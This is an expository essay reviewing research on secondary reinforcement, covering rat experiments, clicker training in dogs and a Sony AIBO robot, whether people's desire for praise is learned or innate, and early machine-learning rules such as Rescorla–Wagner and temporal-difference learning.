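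Fernando and colleagues used safety signals to separate the two. They played the signal to some rats on morphine, with no lever available, to make the signal more pleasant. Other rats received morphine and heard the signal on separate occasions. Later, without the drug, the rats that had heard the signal on morphine pressed the lever more to produce it. Amphetamine had no such effect.

The researchers then repeated the morphine treatment but left the signal out of the first ten minutes of the test. The rats that now valued the signal more pressed more only after their presses began producing it again. If they had been pressing to get the signal, they should have pressed more from the start. Fernando and colleagues conclude that the signal strengthened a habit rather than serving as a goal.

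The rats in this experiment had already experienced the signal while on morphine, so they had had a chance to learn its new value. This makes the result harder to dismiss than Balleine's finding that full rats kept pressing for food, because his rats had not yet eaten the food while full. However, the morphine experiment was small, and a food signal may work differently from a safety signal. Researchers could run a similar test with a food signal, changing its value while the lever is absent and then checking whether pressing changes before the rat hears the signal again. Without such a test, the devaluation results show that a signal can have value of its own, but not that the animal has made it a goal.

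### How quickly the pressing fades

The new-response test weakens the effect it measures, because each press plays the signal without food. Researchers use the same procedure to extinguish a learned response, so one might expect the pressing to fade quickly.

González and colleagues checked this by comparing the first and last five minutes of their lever test. Pressing fell, but the rats that produced the full combination of sound and light still pressed more than the others at the end. The size of the drop did not clearly differ between the groups. Some of the drop may therefore have come from boredom or tiredness, which could also affect rats that produced an unfamiliar sound, rather than from the signal losing value.

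In Burke's healthy rats, the preference for the food cue over the control cue instead grew over three daily sessions of 30 minutes, perhaps because they needed time to learn which action produced which cue. They also heard less of the cue for each press, because it lasted one second and came after every second press on average. In González's experiment, every press produced ten seconds of the signal, the same length as in training, so the rats had more opportunity to learn that food no longer followed.

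## Clicker training in dogs and in a robot dog

Laboratory rats work for a tone in bare chambers. Animal trainers have put the same kind of signal to practical use for decades, usually with a clicker, a small handheld device that makes a sharp double click. Kaplan and Oudeyer (2004), in *Training of autonomous robots*, a patent that borrows the method for machines, describe the steps for a dog that is learning to spin clockwise:

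1. The trainer clicks and then gives a treat, 20 to 50 times, until the click visibly excites the dog.
2. The trainer clicks at the slightest turn of the head to the right. Once the dog turns its head consistently, the trainer clicks only when its body turns too, and so on up to a full spin.
3. The trainer adds a command word, just before or just after the dog spins.
4. The trainer says the word, and clicks and gives a treat only for a proper spin.

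Trainers use the term "shaping" for gradually raising the standard. Signals other than a click can also work. Dorey and Cox recount that in 1952 a *LOOK* magazine reporter challenged Skinner to teach a Dalmatian to run up a wall. Skinner used a camera flash as the signal, and the dog was jumping up the wall within 20 minutes.

Accounts differ on when to feed the dog. In Kaplan and Oudeyer's version, clicks guide the dog towards the spin and the treat comes only at the end. Many trainers instead feed after every click, and one manual that Dorey and Cox quote tells them to do so even after clicking by mistake. Feeding every time protects the click from extinction. When Skinner's rats pressed a lever and got only a sound they associated with food, they had almost stopped within 30 to 50 presses. But feeding after every click also means that the click doesn't replace food.

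### Reward, marker or bridge

Feng, Howell and Bennett (2016), in *How clicker training works*, compare three explanations of how a click could help an animal learn:

- The click may reward the animal, because it has come before food so often. It should then strengthen an action for a while even without food, but only in an animal that has already learned to connect it with food.
- The click may mark the action in memory. A sudden sound makes the animal think back to what it has just done, so it remembers the right action when the food arrives. Any striking sound should work, even one with no connection to food.
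- The click may bridge the delay by filling the time between action and food. A sound that lasts for most of the delay should then work better than a short one.

Bridging has a narrower meaning here than in the earlier discussion of replacing reward, where a signal's learned value bridged the delay. Under this explanation, the sound helps because it lasts, whether or not it has any value.

When food is delayed, an immediate signal that it is coming can make learning much faster. In a 1948 experiment by Grice, rats learned to choose between black and white in a median of 20 trials if food came immediately. With a five-second delay, they needed 580 trials, or 155 if they got an immediate signal that food was coming. All three explanations predict that the signal would help, so this result doesn't help us choose between them.

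One way to test whether a signal acts as a reward or a marker is to give it after wrong choices as well as right ones. A rewarding signal would then strengthen both choices equally, while a marker should still help the animal remember what it chose. Thomas and colleagues tried this in 1983 with rats in a T-shaped maze. Rats that got a distinctive signal after every choice learned in fewer trials than rats that got none, which supports the marking explanation.

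Williams found the opposite in 1991, using two levers and delayed food. Rats learned fastest if they got a signal only after correct presses. Rats that got it after every press did no better than those that got none. Feng and colleagues advise caution, partly because this signal may have been less noticeable than the ones in the maze. When the experiment began, the signal had also never been followed by food, so it could not have been rewarding straight away.

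Cronin's 1980 experiment with pigeons, which Dorey and Cox describe, is harder to explain by marking. The birds chose between two keys, and a correct peck brought food a minute later. A light of one colour came on immediately after the correct peck, and a light of another colour came on just before the food. After an incorrect peck, the colours came in the reverse order and there was no food. An incorrect peck immediately produced the colour that the birds had seen just before eating.

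The pigeons pecked the incorrect key more often because the signal for food had become rewarding enough to draw them away from the food. If the lights had only marked the pecks, the order of the lights should not have mattered.

Rescorla tested bridging in 1982. Pigeons tend to peck at a light that comes before food, even when pecking has no effect. Rescorla taught pigeons that a short sound and a long sound both meant food, then played one of the sounds in the gap between a light and food. The birds pecked more at the light when the long sound filled the gap. Feng and colleagues point out that a longer food signal may also be more rewarding, so the result does not rule out the reward explanation.

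Bridging is an unlikely explanation for how a click works, because a click ends almost at once. Dorey and Cox note that trainers use "bridge" for a short signal between an action and food, and say that longer signals slow learning. Laboratory researchers usually mean a signal between two other events, and find that it works best when it fills the whole gap.

Feng and colleagues conclude that clicks probably work mainly as rewards, though marking and bridging may also help. But Dorey and Cox argue that nobody has shown that a click is a conditioned reinforcer in ordinary animal training. The closest experiment to a new-response test is McCall and Burgin's, with 48 horses. Horses that had learned to connect a buzzer with grain pushed a new flap more often for the buzzer alone than control horses did, but the difference lasted only one 30-minute session. Dorey and Cox add that the horses had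 already learned to push a lever with their noses, so pushing the flap was not really a new action.

### Trials with dogs

Trainers claim that dogs learn faster with a clicker than with food alone. Smith and Davis (2008), in *Clicker increases resistance to extinction but does not decrease training time*, tested this with basenjis in their own homes. Chiandetti, Avella and colleagues (2016), in *Can clicker training facilitate conditioning in dogs?*, added a group that heard a spoken word before the food. Gilchrist, Gunter and colleagues (2021), in *The click is not the trick*, ran three experiments with shelter puppies, also with a spoken word as a third condition.

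| Trial | Dogs in each group | Task | Speed or level of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and Davis | 18 click and food, 17 food only | Touch a traffic cone on command | No clear difference |
| Chiandetti and colleagues | 17 click and food, 17 word and food, 17 food only | Open a bread box by its handle | No clear difference |
| Gilchrist and colleagues, experiment 1 | 30 click and food, 30 word and food, 29 food only | Sit for longer and longer | Food only better than word and food, click in between |
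| Gilchrist and colleagues, experiment 2 | 25 in each of the same three groups | Touch a cone with the trainer farther and farther away | No clear difference |
| Gilchrist and colleagues, experiment 3 | 30 in each of the same three groups | Touch only certain blocks in a row of five | No clear difference |

Smith and Davis gave each clicker dog up to 20 pairings of click and food before training began. The clicker dogs then learned to touch the cone in about 52 trials and the food-only dogs in about 62, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the next stage, the trainer rewarded only every second touch on average, and both groups needed about 26 trials to reach the standard.

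The groups differed only after the food stopped. Dogs that still heard a click for each touch took about 41 trials to give up, and dogs that heard nothing took about 26. Besides the objection that less had changed for the clicker dogs, Smith and Davis mention that these dogs had to learn both that touching the cone no longer brought food and that the click no longer signaled it. In the previous stage, a touch that earned no food had earned no click either, so the click had remained a reliable sign of food until the food stopped.

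Chiandetti and colleagues tested whether clicker training also helps dogs apply what they have learned. The dogs had to open a bread box fully by pushing up its handle with their noses, in eight of ten attempts. At least a week later, each dog got a slightly different bread box and a quite different box with a sliding door, and was not rewarded for opening either. In every group, at least 14 of the 17 dogs solved each problem, and the groups were about equally quick.

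The puppies in Gilchrist's experiments were 8 to 22 weeks old and had probably never been trained. Before the lesson, they got 20 pieces of hot dog, each preceded by a click, the made-up word "chee" or no sound. In the sitting experiment, a puppy first had to sit for one second, and the requirement rose by three seconds after three successes in a row and fell by three seconds after two failures in a row. The puppies that got food without a sound ended up sitting for longer than those that heard "chee". Gilchrist and colleagues suggest that puppies hear people talk so much that they may learn to ignore a spoken sound.

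The cone experiment was meant to give the clicker a better chance, because trainers recommend clickers for work at a distance. The trainer gradually moved back until she was almost six metres from the cone, and walked over to deliver the food after each touch. Puppies in the clicker group completed about one more step on average than those in the word group, but this difference could have been due to chance. Many puppies dropped out before the trainer had moved away, so too few were left to analyse the distance part separately.

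These experiments could detect only medium or large effects, so a small benefit from the click remains possible. The clicks may also have been weak rewards. Feng and colleagues contrast the 20 or so pairings in studies of pets with the 50 to 200 that Skinner used, and note that the pets were not especially hungry. Smith and Davis reply that their dogs went straight to the bowl on hearing the click, before the trainer's hand moved. But this shows only that the dogs expected food, and expecting food after a noise was not enough to make Sharpe's rats work to hear it.

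Results from other species add little evidence that clickers improve learning. Dwarf goats learned to pick out shapes faster when they heard a tone after correct choices, but they also heard a different tone after mistakes, which may explain the improvement. Piglets trained with a click learned to fetch in fewer trials than piglets trained with a word, but then made fewer correct choices between objects. There was no food-only group.

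*What's in a Click?* (Pfaller-Sadovsky, Hurtado-Parrado and colleagues, 2020), a review of 34 studies, is more favourable. It combined six of the studies and found a medium-sized benefit from training with signals such as clicks. However, it compared animals during training with the same animals before any training, so food alone might have produced the same improvement.

### Why prompt food leaves little for the click to do

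If food arrives a second after the dog sits, it already reinforces the sitting well, and a click can improve on it only by arriving slightly sooner. If a reward lost a fifth of its effect with every second of delay, for example, food after one second would keep 80% of its effect, and even a click as good as food could raise this only to 100%. Food after ten seconds would keep about 11%, so an immediate click could make learning several times faster.

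The effects of the click and the food should not simply add up. In a prediction-error account, once the click reliably predicts food, the food is no longer a surprise, and the dog learns little more from it. The click partly replaces the food as the reinforcer.

But the food did not always come so quickly. Gilchrist and colleagues timed a sample of their sessions and found average delays of 1.2 to 4 seconds. Grice's rats had great difficulty with a delay of five seconds, so one might expect a click to have helped the puppies at least a little.

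The dogs in the food-only groups may also have had signals that food was coming. Smith and Davis noticed that some dogs watched the trainer's hand as it moved towards the bowl. In the bread-box experiment, the trainer bent towards where the food would appear. Either movement could become a secondary reinforcer in the same way as a click, so the experiments may have compared the click with another signal rather than with no signal.

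A click should matter more when the dog is far away, is facing another way, or must do several things in quick succession before it can eat. There is still no evidence for this. Williams and colleagues found that a click five seconds before food did not speed up learning in horses. Smith and Davis knew of no experiment on clicker training with a longer delay. A better test would vary the delay with and without a click, and hide the trainer's movements.

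When the trainer is standing beside the dog, a click could even do harm if it delays the food. Such a delay doesn't explain why the food-only puppies did so well at sitting, because they waited slightly longer for food than the others.

Clickers may still make training easier for owners. In a 2018 study by Feng and colleagues, described by Gilchrist and colleagues, owners found it easier to teach their dogs to touch a target with a clicker than with food alone. They reported no such difference for five other tasks, and the researchers did not measure how well the dogs learned.

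### Teaching AIBO to dig

AIBO, a four-legged pet robot made by Sony, had a large set of ready-made behaviours and switched between them according to its programmed drives and its surroundings. Some of these, such as dances and gymnastic moves, rarely appeared. *Robotic clicker training* (Kaplan, Oudeyer and colleagues, 2002) proposed that owners could use clicker training to get AIBO to perform them on command. Kaplan and Oudeyer's patent describes the method in detail.

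The inventors had first tried a simpler approach with a prototype, in which the trainer waited for the robot to sit down by chance and then said "sit". This took too long when the robot had many behaviours to choose from, so the trainer needed a way to steer it towards a rare one.

To clicker-train a robot dog, Kaplan and Oudeyer needed a primary reinforcer. They programmed the robot to treat a pat on the head, detected by a pressure sensor, or the word "Bravo" as one. Recharging the battery would be the obvious equivalent of food, but it would be awkward during a lesson. Human approval was therefore a built-in reward that the robot did not have to learn to value.

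The secondary reinforcer was the word "good", though the owner could choose another signal. There were two ways to teach it:

- The trainer says "good" and then gives a pat or says "Bravo", preferably more than 30 times. The program detects that "good" comes before the primary reinforcer too often for chance, and registers it as a secondary reinforcer.
- The trainer uses a shortcut, such as pressing the robot's left front foot twice, to tell the program that the next signal is a secondary reinforcer.

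The robot then responds to "good" by trying behaviours close to the one it has just performed. A hand-made graph determines which behaviours count as close. Each behaviour is a point, and lines with probabilities show which behaviours can come next. When the robot hears "Bravo", it stores the behaviours that led to it.

Kaplan and Oudeyer illustrate this with digging, in which AIBO sits and scratches the ground with its left front paw. The robot starts by standing, walking and then kicking, and the trainer says nothing. When it sits down, the trainer says "good", because it has to sit in order to dig. It now tries things it can do while sitting. It pushes with both front legs and gets no response, then lifts its left front paw as if waving hello. The trainer says "good" again because digging uses the same paw. After a few more movements of that leg the robot digs, and the trainer says "Bravo".

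The trainer can now add a command word. The robot repeats the word or blinks, and learns the word if the trainer confirms it. The word could refer to digging alone or to the whole sequence of sitting, waving and digging, so the robot first performs the whole sequence. If the trainer says "Bravo", the robot links the command to all three behaviours. Otherwise it tries shorter versions, and may end up linking the command to digging alone.

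### What the robot had to learn

Kaplan and Oudeyer asked several people to train an AIBO in this way. An external computer handled the speech recognition and the learning. People without experience of dog training did not find the method natural at first, but they understood it and came to treat it as a game. After teaching the robot to dig, they competed to teach it rarer and funnier behaviours, often starting from the dig command.

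This shows that the method was usable. The inventors did not report how many people took part, how often they succeeded or how long the training took. They also did not compare the method with training that used "Bravo" alone, so the trials do not show how much "good" contributed. They noticed that people sometimes disagreed with the graph about which behaviours were close to each other, especially when the behaviours were related by purpose and not by movement. A trainer might then say "good" at a sensible moment but lead the robot to try unhelpful behaviours.

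Much of what a dog has to learn was already in AIBO's program. The designers supplied the behaviours, the connections between them, the meaning of "Bravo" and the response to a secondary reinforcer. The robot learned which signal to treat as "good", which behaviours belonged together and which word should trigger them. Trainers could even skip the pairing, since a double press on the foot had the same effect as 30 repetitions.

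In the main version of the method, "good" guided the program's next search, much like "warmer" in a children's guessing game, rather than rewarding the robot as food rewards a dog. This is close to Shahan's suggestion that secondary reinforcers act as signposts towards the primary reinforcer, except that AIBO's designers built the signpost.

Kaplan and Oudeyer also describe a version in which "good" has a lasting effect. If the robot goes from sitting to waving and hears "good", it still explores the behaviours near waving, but it also becomes more likely to go from sitting to waving in future. The signal would then strengthen what the robot had just done, as a secondary reinforcer should. The inventors considered this version more interesting, but preferred the fixed graph because it was simpler and made the robot's behaviour easier to predict.

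## Praise and disapproval in people and dogs

The robot dog AIBO treated a pat or "Bravo" as a reward because its designers had written that into its program. People work for approval too, but psychologists disagree about whether they learn to want it. Children may learn to want approval because it often comes with food, comfort or help, which would make it a secondary reinforcer, or they may want it from birth, as they want food.

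Everyone has to learn to like spoken praise, because "good" is only a sound to a newborn. The dispute is about how the word gains its value. A child could learn that "good" goes with milk and help, or with a warm response from an adult, which the child wanted anyway.

### Approval as a kind of money

Skinner made the best-known case for learning in *Science and Human Behavior* (1953). A signal that has come only before food should lose much of its appeal after a meal, but one that has come before food, water, warmth and help should keep working, because a person is nearly always short of at least one of the four. Skinner called such a signal a generalised reinforcer, and his examples included money, attention and approval. On this view, approval matters to children because adults who approve of them are more likely to feed, comfort and help them. Skinner also thought that people eventually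 seek approval even when none of these benefits follow.

Tokens are the closest laboratory equivalent of praise. In 1936 John Wolfe reported that chimpanzees that had learned to exchange poker chips for grapes in a vending machine would then work to get the chips, even when they had to wait to exchange them. Chimpanzees have no inborn interest in poker chips, so they must have learned to value them. But the chips could still be exchanged for grapes, so we cannot tell from this how long the animals would have worked for worthless ones. Praise also differs from tokens in that a child cannot save it up and exchange it for a biscuit.

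Skinner claimed that pairing a signal with many rewards, which makes it a generalised reinforcer, gives it more value than pairing it with one. According to Rigoli, experiments have given this "at best modest support", and nobody has definitively proved that generalised reinforcers have special properties. Rigoli suggests that the number of situations may matter more than the number of rewards. Money would then be worth more to someone who has used it in several towns' markets than to someone who has used it in only one. Nobody has tested this systematically either.

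### Giving value to praise

If praise gets its value from pairing, researchers should be able to create that value in people who don't respond to praise. Dozier, Iwata and colleagues (2012), in *A comparison of two pairing procedures to establish praise as a reinforcer*, tried this with 12 people with intellectual disabilities, nearly all adults. None of them would do a simple action just for praise. For each person, the researchers chose ten phrases they were unlikely to have heard before, such as "you go girl", and said them enthusiastically.

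For four of the participants, a therapist said a phrase every 15 seconds and immediately handed over a favourite snack, whatever the person was doing. A new-response test followed every 200 pairings, in which an easy action such as touching a knee earned praise but no snack. Three people still hardly responded after 1,600, 1,800 and 2,400 pairings. The fourth responded more at first but did not keep it up.

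The other eight participants got praise and a snack together only when they did a particular action. The therapist then stopped giving snacks. Four people soon stopped doing the action. The other four kept doing it when it earned praise, but rarely did it when it earned nothing.

Bugelski's problem with the clicking lever also applies here, because a session with praise resembles the training more than a session without it does. But Dozier and colleagues then used praise alone to increase two other actions in each of these four people. Those actions had never earned food, so praise had clearly become a reinforcer for all four. One man, for example, stepped onto a stair more often when he was praised for it, less often when the praise stopped, and more often again when it returned.

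It is less clear why the snacks had to be earned. The pairings were divided among ten phrases, but each phrase still came before food about 160 to 240 times, which is more than most clicker trainers would use. Perhaps the people who got a snack every 15 seconds regardless of what they did had little reason to listen to the therapist. Dozier and colleagues suggest that a less predictable schedule might have worked better. They also caution that they did not set out to compare the two procedures, and the groups were small enough for differences between the people to explain the result.

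Other attempts have also had partial success. In *The Effects of Contingent Pairing on Establishing Praise as a Reinforcer*, children with autism pressed a button more for praise after researchers paired praise with a primary reinforcer, and six one-minute pairing sessions worked better than three. Collins (2012), in *Establishing conditioned reinforcers via a schedule thinning procedure*, gradually reduced how often a reward followed the signal. This worked moderately well for two participants and failed for the third. Praise was no easier to turn into a reinforcer than a non-social signal.

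These experiments show that some people can learn to value praise through pairing, but not that most people come to value it this way. Dozier's participants were 17 to 56 years old and had presumably heard plenty of praise, often from people who also fed and helped them. If ordinary pairing were enough, they should already have valued praise. Either they learned unusually little from those pairings, or most people have some other reason to care about praise.

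Praise does not work on every child without a disability, though. *Assessing Social Consequences for Task Completion in Individuals with Autism Spectrum Disorder* describes a study of six preschoolers doing tasks they had already mastered. Praise was an effective reinforcer for two of them, one with autism and one with a developmental delay, but not for any of the three children without a diagnosis. When the researchers tried praise with four of the children on a new task, it did not work for any of them.

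### Wanting approval from birth

Babies respond to adult attention long before they understand praise. In a 1959 experiment by Rheingold, Gewirtz and Ross, whenever a three-month-old made a sound, an adult smiled, clucked and lightly touched the baby's stomach. The babies began to make more sounds, then made fewer when the adult stopped responding.

This doesn't rule out learning, because a three-month-old has already had hundreds of feeds from adults who smile and talk. The touch may also have been pleasant in itself. In 1975, Bloom and Esposito found that babies became just as vocal when the attention did not depend on the sounds they made, so the attention may have excited the babies in general rather than rewarded them for making sounds.

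Rigoli also cites broader, cross-cultural evidence that very young children not only seek closeness to adults but help and collaborate with them without prompting. It would be surprising if such different upbringings all taught the same thing so early, even though these children have also had time to learn that adults are useful.

Another argument is that people can be deprived of approval, as they can of food. *Formal Definitions of "Primary" and "Secondary" Reinforcers Promote More Efficient Animal Training* (Westlund, 2018) lists human approval as a primary reinforcer and cites a 1958 experiment by Gewirtz and Baer, which found that approval had more effect on children who had just spent 20 minutes alone. This resembles the way hunger makes food more rewarding, although being alone in an unfamiliar place could also have made the children anxious for reassurance.

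Children may also come to want something just because they see other children getting it. Rigoli describes an experiment by Greer and Singer-Dudek in which children aged three to five got a plastic disc for each correct answer. At first the discs made no difference to their performance. After the children watched other children receive discs, the discs did improve their performance, even though the children had never been able to exchange them for anything. A younger sister might start wanting praise in the same way, by watching her brother get it.

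### Byrnes's Approval Reward

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies human motives partly to find out whether designers should build similar ones into machines, proposed a detailed account of an inborn drive in 2025. He calls it Approval Reward. It has three main parts:

- A person feels pleasure when someone else seems to feel good about them or what they are doing, and displeasure when someone seems to feel bad about it.
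- The effect is strongest when the other person is a friend or someone they admire, and when the interaction feels important.
- Imagining the other person's reaction produces a weaker version of the same reward.

Byrnes uses the third part to explain pride. Someone whose friends like baggy jeans may enjoy wearing a pair alone at home because they briefly imagine how those friends would react. The same mechanism would make people reluctant to break a friend's rules even when the friend could never find out. Byrnes suspects that many people imagine themselves through others' eyes thousands of times a day, often without noticing.

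Much of this is hypothesis. Byrnes attributes the reward to a circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem, two regions deep in the brain, but acknowledges that nobody has identified the neurons that would distinguish friends from enemies. The figure of thousands of imagined reactions is also a guess. Most of the support comes from everyday observation and introspection. For example, Byrnes noticed an urge to reread his own blog posts after someone important to him had complimented them, and concluded that he was imagining that person reading along.

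Enjoying imagined approval is not good evidence that the drive is inborn. People also enjoy imagining a lottery win, and they had to learn to value money. The second part of the account better distinguishes it from Skinner's. If approval stands for food and help, children should care most about the approval of whoever provides them. Byrnes observes that 13-year-olds instead tend to copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds, including the parents who buy their food. A follower of Skinner could reply that older teenagers control other things a 13-year-old wants, such as company and invitations.

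### What dogs choose

Dogs are a useful comparison because researchers can control what a dog gets for approaching a person. In *Shut up and pet me!* (2014), Feuerbacher and Wynne let each dog move freely between two people. One person petted the dog whenever it was close, and the other praised it. After five minutes, the two people swapped roles.

Dogs preferred petting to praise, whether they lived in a shelter or with an owner. On the blog Do You Believe in Dog (2015), Feuerbacher reports that shelter dogs spent an average of 3.5 of the first 5 minutes with the person petting them and 7 seconds with the person praising them. When the two people switched roles, the dogs moved to whoever was now petting, and some left their own owner for a stranger.

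The dogs might have liked praise but liked petting more, so the researchers also tested one person at a time. Dogs stayed no longer with someone who praised them than with someone who ignored them. Feuerbacher and Wynne conclude that a dog probably has to learn to value praise through specific training. This fits the experiment in which the word "chee" before food did not help teach puppies to sit.

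The test put praise at a disadvantage compared with ordinary life. People rarely praise a dog for minutes on end, and they usually pet it or reach for its lead at the same time. A short "good girl" that often comes before a walk could be rewarding even if continuous praise is not. The experiment also measured how long dogs stayed near a person, not whether they would learn a new action to hear praise.

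Petting looks more like a primary reinforcer. Dogs petted in eight three-minute sessions spent almost all the time beside the person and showed no sign of losing interest. But petting is a weaker reward than food. In *Relative efficacy of human social interaction and food as reinforcers*, Feuerbacher and Wynne (2012) found that most shelter dogs, pet dogs and hand-reared wolves responded less, and more slowly, for brief social contact than for food.

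Some of that weakness may have come from giving the contact too often. *Social interaction can function as a reinforcer for dogs* (2023) limited sessions to ten trials and spread them out. Dogs then responded more for petting combined with praise than for nothing, and four seconds worked as well as 30. They still responded faster for food, and one of the three dogs responded twice as often for food.

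Dogs therefore seem to like touch without much training, but not praise on its own. A dog that runs to its owner at the words "good dog" may do so because petting usually follows them. People may be different, since human babies depend on faces and voices in ways that puppies do not.

### Why brain scans do not settle it

Several teams have used brain scans to compare responses to approval and money. Izuma and colleagues scanned 19 people during a card game in which they won small sums (*Processing of social and monetary rewards in the human striatum*, 2008). The participants then filled in personality questionnaires and introduced themselves on video. On another day, they were scanned while reading descriptions of themselves, which were presented as strangers' impressions but had been chosen in advance by the researchers. Both the money and the flattering descriptions activated parts of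 the striatum, a brain region that responds to many kinds of reward.

One brain area can contain different groups of neurons, so the overlap may not mean that the same neurons respond to both rewards. Wake and Izuma (2017), in *A common neural code for social and monetary rewards*, looked for more detailed similarities in the same scans. They trained a program to tell large winnings from none by the pattern of activity in the left caudate nucleus, part of the striatum. The program then told very flattering descriptions from neutral ones with 59.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A program trained on the descriptions told large winnings from none with 55.3% accuracy. In the left putamen, another part of the striatum that responded to both rewards, the researchers detected no similarity between the patterns.

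These results are modest evidence that the same neurons respond to money and approval. Winning yen, a learned reward, activates the striatum, as do primary rewards such as food. So even a perfect match between the patterns of activity for money and approval wouldn't show whether approval is an inborn reward or a learned one.

The overlap also varies between studies. *Blunted ventral striatal reactivity to social reward*, a study of people with psychosis, found it again. In *Your smile won't affect me*, people expecting to see a happy face showed activity in the brain's reward areas, but people expecting money did not. The same study links hostility from a mother during childhood to differences in how the adult brain responds to reward. Such hostility could prevent someone from learning to value approval, or it could weaken an innate drive for it.

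### What a scolding does

A scolding can work in several ways, so disapproval is not simply the opposite of praise. The scolding may act as a punisher, either because a harsh voice is unpleasant from birth or because it has become a conditioned punisher by coming before a smack or the loss of a treat.

A scolding may also give a dog useful information without being unpleasant. A dog that hears "no" on its way to an empty bowl may turn around because the word means the biscuit is somewhere else. In that case, a "no" said in a friendly tone would work just as well.

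A scolding may act as a reward because it is a form of attention. In a 1968 study by Madsen and colleagues, first-graders stood up more during lessons when their teachers told them to sit down more often. The teachers saw the children sit down each time, so they could easily have believed that the commands were working. Conversely, even a compliment might punish someone who finds social contact unpleasant, and Dozier and colleagues cite research on such people.

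A researcher could separate these effects by following a child's action with a scolding, a calm remark of the same length, or nothing. If the child wants attention, both the scolding and the remark should make the action more common. If only the scolding makes it less common, the harshness is probably the cause. To rule out the possibility that the scolding works by giving the child information, the researcher would need an action that doesn't affect whether the child gets anything else.

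A scolding may hurt without changing the behaviour it was meant to stop. Byrnes points out that people can escape disapproval by avoiding the person who expresses it, or by coming to see that person as unimportant or as an enemy. For example, someone whose friends mock a hobby may keep the hobby and find new friends.

Byrnes's account does not as easily explain why people scold others for harmless things such as unfashionable clothes. Scolding may win approval in a group that already admires people who defend its rules, but that does not explain how the scolding began. Byrnes suggests that it grew out of ordinary conflicts. People get angry at those who get in their way, so others learn to read anger as a sign of what someone cares about. Anger at a rule-breaker then becomes a way to show loyalty to the rule. He presents this as speculation too.

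### An experiment that could decide

Westlund describes a difference that researchers could use to test whether a reinforcer is primary or secondary. Secondary reinforcers are subject to extinction, whereas a primary reinforcer stops working when the animal has had enough of it and works again after a break.

Imagine an experiment in which a stranger praises people for pressing a button but never gives them anything else. If praise is only a secondary reinforcer, they should press less from one session to the next. If it is primary, they may tire of it within a session but should start each session as keenly as the last. Telling these apart would take many sessions, because even extinguished responses recover somewhat after a rest, as salivation did in Pavlov's dog.

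But people would still get praise outside the laboratory, where it often does lead to other rewards. A decisive experiment would have to control, from birth, what approval is paired with. Researchers could raise two groups of puppies with the same amount of human company and petting. One group would get all its food from people, and the other from a machine when nobody was around. If both groups later learned a new action equally well for petting alone, the value of petting could not have come from food. The same method could test praise, as long as nobody praised the puppies while petting them. Nobody could ethically raise children this way, so the evidence about people will probably remain indirect.

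Whether praise is a learned reward matters most when someone plans to give praise alone. Dozier and colleagues describe a 1966 experiment in which Lovaas and colleagues taught children that "good" meant they could approach an adult and get food. The children then pressed a lever just to hear the word, and kept doing so for many sessions as long as "good" still signalled food at other times. When "good" no longer signalled food, they eventually stopped pressing, even though they still got food now and then. Sainsbury and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of a discrimination training procedure for establishing praise as a reinforcer*, also found that praise lost its effect on autistic children without continued training.

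Both results count against Skinner's idea that approval can keep its value after the rewards it once led to have stopped, at least for children who had to learn that value from food. An inborn desire for approval should last longer. If children want warmth from birth and learn that "good" is a sign of it, the word should keep its value without food, but it could still lose that value if a bored parent said it fifty times a day without showing any warmth.

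## A learning algorithm that reproduces second-order conditioning

A program learning chess may get no reward until the game is over. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, proposed dealing with such delays by building secondary reinforcement into machines. He imagined a trainer who sends the machine a reward signal when it succeeds. The signal makes the machine more likely to repeat its recent decisions. The trainer has to recognise success but doesn't have to know how to solve the problem.

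This works badly when success is rare or depends on many decisions, because the machine has no way to determine which decisions led to the success. Minsky discussed Friedberg's program for writing other programs, which rewarded each instruction separately whenever an attempt succeeded. It took about a thousand times longer than pure guessing would have.

Minsky's remedy was an extra unit that learns which signals tend to come before reward, and then produces the reward signal when one of them appears. Such a signal could be a solved subproblem or a word of encouragement. After good early training, the machine might no longer need the trainer. If the unit could also learn from the reward signals it produced, value could pass back along a chain of subproblems.

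But Minsky warned that signals might then keep rewarding one another and the machine's values could drift away from anything useful. He suspected that the same difficulty might explain why Pavlov's laboratory had found such chains so hard to produce in animals.

Minsky did not say how the unit should learn, but Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which Minsky praised, came close to an answer. The program scored each position, then looked several moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach. If the score from looking ahead differed from the original score, the program adjusted its scoring to bring the two closer. It could learn from every move, because a later estimate served as the target for an earlier one.

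### What the Rescorla–Wagner rule leaves out

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published what became the most influential rule for Pavlovian learning. It compares the food an animal expected with the food it got. For each signal that is present, the strength *V* of its link to food changes by

ΔV = α × (λ − ΣV)

Here λ is 1 if food arrives and 0 if it does not, ΣV is the combined prediction of all the signals present, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. If α is 0.1, the strength of a metronome rises from 0 to 0.1 after its first pairing with food and to 0.19 after the second, and it approaches 1 with further pairings.

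The rule easily explains blocking, as Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) point out in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*. Leon Kamin had discovered that a rat that fully expects an outcome after one cue learns almost nothing about a new cue added to the first. According to the rule, the old cue leaves no error to learn from, since λ − ΣV is 1 − 1 = 0.

The rule fails with Frolov's black square, which made a dog salivate even though it had preceded only a metronome, never food. The metronome has a strength of 1, and λ is 0 because there is no food. If we treat the square as a separate event, the dog expected nothing and got nothing, so the square's strength stays at 0. If we treat the square and the metronome as a compound, the error is 0 − (0 + 1) = −1, and the square's strength falls to −0.1. A negative strength is consistent with the whistle becoming an inhibitor in Pavlov's laboratory,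 but not with the dog salivating at the square.

*SSCC TD* mentions one possible solution, treating an established signal as if it were food. But the rule does not specify how much food a metronome should count as, or how that amount changes as the metronome loses associative strength.

### Comparing one prediction with the next

In the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed a rule that fills this gap. They called it temporal-difference learning, because it uses the difference between predictions at successive moments. It follows from the earlier formula for total future reward:

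G(t) = R(t+1) + γ·R(t+2) + γ²·R(t+3) + …

Every term after the first contains the discount factor γ. Taking one γ out of these terms leaves R(t+2) + γ·R(t+3) + …, which is the total from the next step onward. So

G(t) = R(t+1) + γ·G(t+1)

A correct value function has to follow the same pattern. On average, the value of a state should equal the next reward plus γ times the value of the next state. The agent can check this after a single step, and the prediction error is the amount by which the two sides differ:

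error = reward + γ × value of next state − value of this state

The agent then corrects the value of the state it has just left:

new value = old value + α × error

The value of the next state is also an estimate, so the agent corrects one guess with another. This usually helps because the agent knows more when it makes the later guess. For example, a driver who finds the motorway jammed can correct the travel time they estimated at home without waiting until they arrive.

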